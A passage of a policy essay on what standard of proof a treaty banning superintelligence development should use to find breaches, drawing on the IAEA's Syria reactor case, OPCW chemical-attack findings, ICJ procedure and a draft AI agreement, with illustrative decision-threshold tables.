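| Someone also used it to train a banned model | 59% | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| B's government also knew | 47% | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

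The states drafting the treaty could write a standard of proof into it. If they did not, the judges would choose one, probably based on how grave they thought the charge was.

### Fully conclusive evidence

The best argument for the highest standard is that a finding of breach could lead to sanctions or war. Accusers may also have mixed motives, because a state that is behind in AI gains from shutting down a competitor's data centres. Governments might refuse to join a ban if they feared being condemned on weak evidence, and a ban achieves little if the countries able to break it stay out.

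The main objection to a high threshold is that a state that hid its violation well would almost never lose. Unlike the Srebrenica massacre, a training run leaves no graves or survivors, and the accused state could erase the records and move the model before the first hearing.

Advocates of a ban could make breaches even harder to prove if their treaty presents them as grave offences, because the Court requires its strongest proof for charges of exceptional gravity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, suggests in a footnote that states might explore extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence.

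### Clear and convincing evidence

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission has already used this intermediate standard for serious charges between states. Eritrea and Ethiopia set up the Commission, a panel of five arbitrators, after their 1998–2000 border war to decide claims arising from violations of international law. In its first awards, on prisoners of war (2003), it required clear and convincing evidence because some of the allegations were so grave. It refused to require a higher standard for conduct that might also be criminal, because it was judging states rather than individuals.

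The Commission still made serious findings. It held Eritrea responsible for widespread abuse of Ethiopian prisoners and for refusing to let the International Committee of the Red Cross visit them until August 2000. When it set compensation in 2009, it required clear and convincing evidence that damage had occurred but accepted weaker proof of the amount.

For AI, this standard would let other governments impose sanctions knowing that a breach was highly probable, without requiring the accuser to remove every reasonable doubt. But an accuser may still be unable to meet it. The Commission worked after the war and had former prisoners as witnesses, while State A has one technician who heard about the banned training from a colleague. In the table, State A's claim about the training fails this standard too.

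### The balance of probabilities

A balance of probabilities treats a false finding and a missed breach as equally bad. This is attractive if the banned technology threatens people in every country, because there is no obvious reason to protect the accused government more than everyone else. A state without access to the site is also more likely to meet this standard than a stricter one.

A balance-of-probabilities standard would produce many errors in close cases. If judges found a breach in 100 cases that each looked 55 per cent likely, about 45 of the findings would be wrong. A determined accuser would also need only a little misleading intelligence to push a doubtful case above the threshold.

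### A graduated scheme

A treaty could instead require different levels of proof for different steps. An inspection would require only modest suspicion, a temporary halt to the suspected training would require stronger evidence, and a finding of breach would require the strongest. The best argument for this is that the early steps produce evidence for the later ones. The judges were only 60 per cent sure about the training because nobody had been inside the hall. Inspectors might settle the question by spending an hour with the hall's operating records.

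Its main weakness is that a hostile state could abuse the lower steps. Inspectors may learn trade or military secrets, and a halt costs money even if the accused is later cleared. A government could therefore seriously harm a rival through repeated accusations without proving any of them. Other states may also treat the decision to inspect as a finding of guilt, much as the press has mistaken the Court's interim orders for verdicts.

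### How inspectors judged Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The next year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not hide nuclear activities, received information that the building had been an unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help. By then the site had been cleared and levelled.

Syria let inspectors visit in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the missiles that hit the building, which it described as a former non-nuclear military installation with a missile-related function. It gave no further access to the site or to three others allegedly connected with it, arguing that military sites were outside its duties to the agency.

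The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) compared the physical evidence with Syria's claim that the bombed building was for missiles. The building's dimensions were similar to those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The site's pumps could supply enough river water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, which a missile building would not need. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water treatment plant, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing. The agency also thought it improbable that the uranium came from the missiles used in the bombing, given the shape and distribution of the particles.

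The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof is impossible in this kind of work, so inspectors must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. Yukiya Amano, who headed the agency at the time, called the conclusion its "best assessment", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency had too little information to assess the other three sites.

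Two weeks later, on 9 June 2011, the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, adopted a resolution. In it, the Board cited the "very likely" conclusion but found, without qualification, that Syria had broken its obligations by building an undeclared reactor. The Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council.

Syria's new government opened the sites to inspectors after Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the agency then found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and established that the reactor's fuel had been made in Syria. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, as saying that the reactor was "almost completed" and that the old government had very possibly set off explosions to hinder any investigation.

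Murphy's two articles describe the new conclusion differently. The first says the agency confirmed that the building was a reactor. The second, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026), says the agency confirmed that this was "very likely". The difference hardly matters now that the agency has tonnes of reactor fuel under its control.

The 2011 finding has therefore held up well, which gives some support to acting on less than certainty, though it is only one case. Caution about the other three sites may have done harm. In 2025 the agency confirmed that samples from locations linked to the reactor contained processed uranium (the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*). If the fuel was at one of those locations in 2011, it stayed outside international control for another 15 years.

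It would be harder to conclude that banned AI training was "very likely". A reactor needs a different building from a missile store, but a banned training run can use the same building, chips and cooling as a permitted one. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, acknowledges that benign and dangerous AI activities are hard to tell apart.

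### "Reasonable grounds" for chemical attacks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a team in 2019 to identify who had used such weapons in Syria. Its first report, OPCW (2020), covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian military planes had twice dropped bombs containing sarin, a nerve agent, and that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a hospital. The attacks affected at least 106 people in total.

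Syria did not let the team visit the town or question people in government territory. The investigators relied on interviews, samples, the remains of the weapons, expert advice and information from other states, and compared several possible explanations. They wrote that their conclusions were the only ones they could reasonably reach from all the information. This is close to the International Court of Justice's test for inferring genocidal intent, so the modest label may understate how strong the team thought its case was. The team thought such attacks required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish the specific chain of command.

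The team could establish facts, but only the OPCW's member states could make a final finding that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria lost its voting rights in 2021, the first time the organisation had imposed this penalty, and got them back in July 2026, as Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports.

A later investigation blamed the Syrian air force for a 2018 attack on Douma. Al-Monitor (2023) lists 70 environmental and biomedical samples and 66 witness statements among the evidence. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons and did not recognise the investigators' authority, according to The Journal (2023). An accused state can also easily reply to a finding of "reasonable grounds" that investigators who were sure would have said so.

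In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets had been found in Syria. The discovery proves that the former government concealed weapons from inspectors, but it doesn't prove which aircraft bombed Ltamenah.

"Reasonable grounds" suited a process in which investigators reported and member states then chose a fairly mild penalty. That standard would be too weak for a judgment that led directly to severe sanctions, unless the judges also checked that no other reasonable explanation remained.

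### Duties that are easier to enforce

Syria had a duty to declare nuclear facilities, so the IAEA's Board could find that building the reactor in secret was a breach without finding that Syria wanted a bomb. On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board also referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and it did not know how much was left. The Board did not need proof that Iran had built a weapon to make the referral.

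The draft AI agreement has similar duties:

- **Monitored sites:** more than 16 H100s, or equivalent computing power, are unlawful outside a monitored facility.
- **Access:** a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect.
- **Concealment:** a state may not deliberately hide its activities from satellites and other means of surveillance.
- **Whistleblowers:** retaliating against someone who reports a violation is itself a violation.
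- **Private companies:** a state must prevent prohibited research by anyone in its jurisdiction, as well as refraining from it.

The last duty would help State A if the hall had been doing banned research, because A would no longer have to prove what the government knew. On the figures in the table, that raises the probability of a breach from 47 to 59 per cent. The probability of a breach of the duty to declare the site is 98 per cent, but that is a lesser offence.

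A state with a valuable secret might happily accept condemnation for a lesser offence, such as refusing inspectors. A light penalty for refusal would lead every guilty state to refuse, but one as heavy as the penalty for banned training would punish innocent states that are protecting military secrets. For declared sites, the draft sensibly requires the owner to switch off the chips if the treaty's technical body cannot verify what they are doing, and to keep them off until it can. The owner loses the use of the chips while the doubt lasts, but nobody has to declare the state guilty of secret training.

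These duties would not catch everything, since a training run split between two groups of 16 H100s would still escape registration.

### How the consequences change the threshold

The rule p > F / (F + M) can show how much proof each response needs, where p is the probability that the accused state is guilty, F is the harm of acting against an innocent state, and M is the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. The figures below are invented, with the harm of a needless inspection set at 1. The columns give figures for people who think the banned AI is moderately, very or extremely dangerous.

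| Response | F | Threshold if M = 20 | Threshold if M = 60 | Threshold if M = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Temporary halt | 5 | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Sanctions | 60 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Armed attack | 180 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The threshold rises with the severity of the response in every column, so people who disagree about the danger of AI could still agree on a graduated scheme, though they would disagree about the levels. For sanctions, someone with the first column's view would want clear and convincing evidence, someone with the second's would accept a balance of probabilities, and someone with the third's would act even against states that were probably innocent.

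A court could not honestly call that last result a finding of breach, because the alleged breach probably did not happen. Governments that want to act on a 25 per cent chance should use measures that do not declare anyone guilty, such as inspections, halts or export controls.

Inspections also need a limit, and the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one state's territory. If each inspected site had a 5 per cent chance of hiding a violation, 20 inspections would find one on average. If the chance were 0.6 per cent, finding one would take more than eight years on average, and the accused state would have reason to complain long before then.

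M should measure the harm from missing a particular project, not the harm from AI in general, and that harm may be small. The draft lists two publicly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about four and five times its own training limit. A secret training run of this size would be a clear breach, but it might only produce a model like those anyone can already download. If M were instead set at a million, the rule would permit an attack at a probability of about 0.02 per cent, a threshold that almost any rumour would meet.

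F is also larger when the accused state is powerful, because a mistaken attack on the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that killed millions. An estimate that includes the worst outcome of missing a secret project should include this outcome too.

M should also include only the harm that the response could still prevent. If a state has already copied its model to other sites, bombing the original data centre would prevent little of that harm. If an attack would prevent only a quarter of the harm in the last column, M falls from 180 to 45, and the threshold for attacking rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

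### The fear of a missed project and of a false accusation

People who fear a missed project can point to Dair Alzour. Israel was right about the reactor and bombed it shortly before completion, whereas the IAEA took until 2011 to reach its conclusion. A trained AI model is also much easier to copy and hide than a reactor, so waiting may lose the only chance to stop it. The draft argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from advanced AI would be unacceptable.

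People who fear a false accusation can point to the mistaken American claims that helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. They can also object that inspectors had no chance to examine Dair Alzour before the bombing. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* quotes Amano, who called the attack "deeply regrettable" and said that the case should have gone to the IAEA. The bombing and the clearance that followed destroyed much of the evidence, which made the accusation harder to verify even though it was correct.

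The Iraq and Syria cases show that governments will use force based on intelligence that nobody outside has tested, which is a strong argument for fast inspections. A quick inspection might have exposed the reactor in Syria. In Iraq, inspectors were at work until a few days before the invasion, and giving them more time might have prevented it. Two cases are too few to show how often such accusations are right.

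### Can a court act in time?

The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment against Myanmar. An AI project could start and finish many times over in that period.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s complete 10²⁴ operations | Under 18 hours |
| A state admits inspectors under the draft agreement | 24 hours |
| The Court orders Russia to suspend its operations in Ukraine (2022) | Under three weeks from filing |
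| The Court makes its first order against Myanmar (2020) | About ten weeks from filing |
| The fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre | About four months |
| The OPCW team reports on Ltamenah | Three years from the attacks |
| The IAEA reaches its conclusion on Dair Alzour | Almost four years from the bombing |
| The Court gives judgment against Myanmar (2026) | Seven years from filing |

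Finke (2026) gives the construction time in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and also puts the American lead over China in AI models at around seven months. If a judgment took seven years, the race might be long over before the Court established who had cheated.

Technical progress could also make the treaty's terms outdated. According to the draft, better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for seven years, the number would fall by a factor of 3⁷, or about 2,200. A model that needed 10²⁴ operations when A filed its case would need fewer than 5 × 10²⁰ by the time of the judgment, far below the 10²² at which the draft begins to require monitoring. The draft would restrict research into such algorithms, so progress might slow, but the people running a secret project would have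 a strong reason to continue that research.

Provisional measures are the only part of the Court's procedure that could move fast enough for a dispute over AI development. State A could ask the Court to order B to preserve its logs, stop training at the hall, report regularly and admit inspectors. The request for inspectors seems more likely to succeed than it once did. The Court did not grant The Gambia's request for access in 2020, but in May 2024 it ordered Israel to ensure access to Gaza for UN bodies investigating allegations of genocide.

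An innocent state could afford a short, limited halt. If chips rent for $2 an hour (an assumed price), leaving 20,000 of them idle for 30 days costs about $29 million, and the treaty could require A to pay if its accusation proved baseless. A six-month halt to a whole country's AI industry would do far more damage and should require much stronger evidence.

An order to preserve evidence would raise an unusual problem, because the best evidence might be the banned model itself. Nobody could prove the breach if B deleted the model, but B may use or copy it if it is kept. Inspectors could seal the storage devices and monitor them until the case ends, much as the IAEA now keeps Syria's uranium under surveillance.

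The Court cannot enforce its orders, however. Russia continued its war after the Court ordered it in March 2022 to stop, and an accused state could secretly copy a model while publicly obeying a halt. Provisional measures would work best where inspectors were already in the country and could immediately check whether the machines were off.

### What AI treaty proposals contain

The draft agreement is precise about many technical matters but vague about proof. It allows a challenge inspection on "credible information" and "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military attacks, on "credible evidence". Its article on disputes lets the Executive Council decide that a state has violated the agreement but doesn't state how sure the Council must be. The Council can then call for sanctions, require the state to give up hardware, or recommend protective actions.

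It does require an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines are short so that states might wait for a ruling before they use force. But without a standard of proof, a Council under pressure to decide within days could accept whatever evidence its strongest members found convincing.

The draft also makes some drastic measures easier to start than an inspection, which is the reverse of how a graduated scheme should work. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. But a single state may take protective actions if it has credible evidence, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. The draft limits such actions to what is necessary and proportionate, and calls for sanctions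 and other steps first except in emergencies. Even so, a state that could not get inspectors into a suspicious building might conclude that it was entitled to destroy it.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published by the institute where the draft's authors work, explains that the basic prohibition is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It covers both developing superintelligence and permitting others to work towards it. This helps define what an accuser must prove, but not to what standard.

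Finke mainly discusses when limits on AI should end, but also describes two ways earlier proposals expect states to respond to violations. One is to use ordinary tools such as sanctions or the Security Council. The other is for the parties to hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The keys would make a temporary halt quick and reversible, which is a reason for a low threshold of proof. But they would also let one state stop another's computers on a pretext, so the treaty would still need to specify how much evidence justifies withholding a key and how soon someone must review the decision.

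### Which choice fits which treaty

If a finding leads only to an inspection, modest suspicion is enough on almost any view of AI's dangers. This holds as long as inspectors protect secrets, the treaty limits repeated requests and the accused state has no veto. A short halt needs more evidence, but that evidence need not show that the accused state is probably guilty.

If a finding of secret training would bring severe sanctions, clear and convincing evidence is the best default standard for people who think the danger is serious but not overwhelming. People who think a missed project could be catastrophic have a good argument for using the balance of probabilities instead. They have a better argument for lowering the thresholds for inspections and halts, which can stop a project sooner than sanctions and do less harm to an innocent state.

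The case for requiring fully conclusive evidence is strongest when the finding would authorise an attack, particularly on a state with nuclear weapons. The main exception would be an imminent danger that no inspection or halt to development could prevent. But the Court takes weeks to issue even an interim order, so governments would probably decide whether such a danger existed before it did.

The right standard also depends on how much access the treaty provides. If inspectors can enter data centres and examine their records, honest states can clear themselves and accusers can obtain good evidence, so fewer cheats escape under a high standard. Without inspections, almost every competent cheat would escape under that standard, so the drafters would have to accept either a lower standard and more false findings, or a ban that could rarely be enforced in court.
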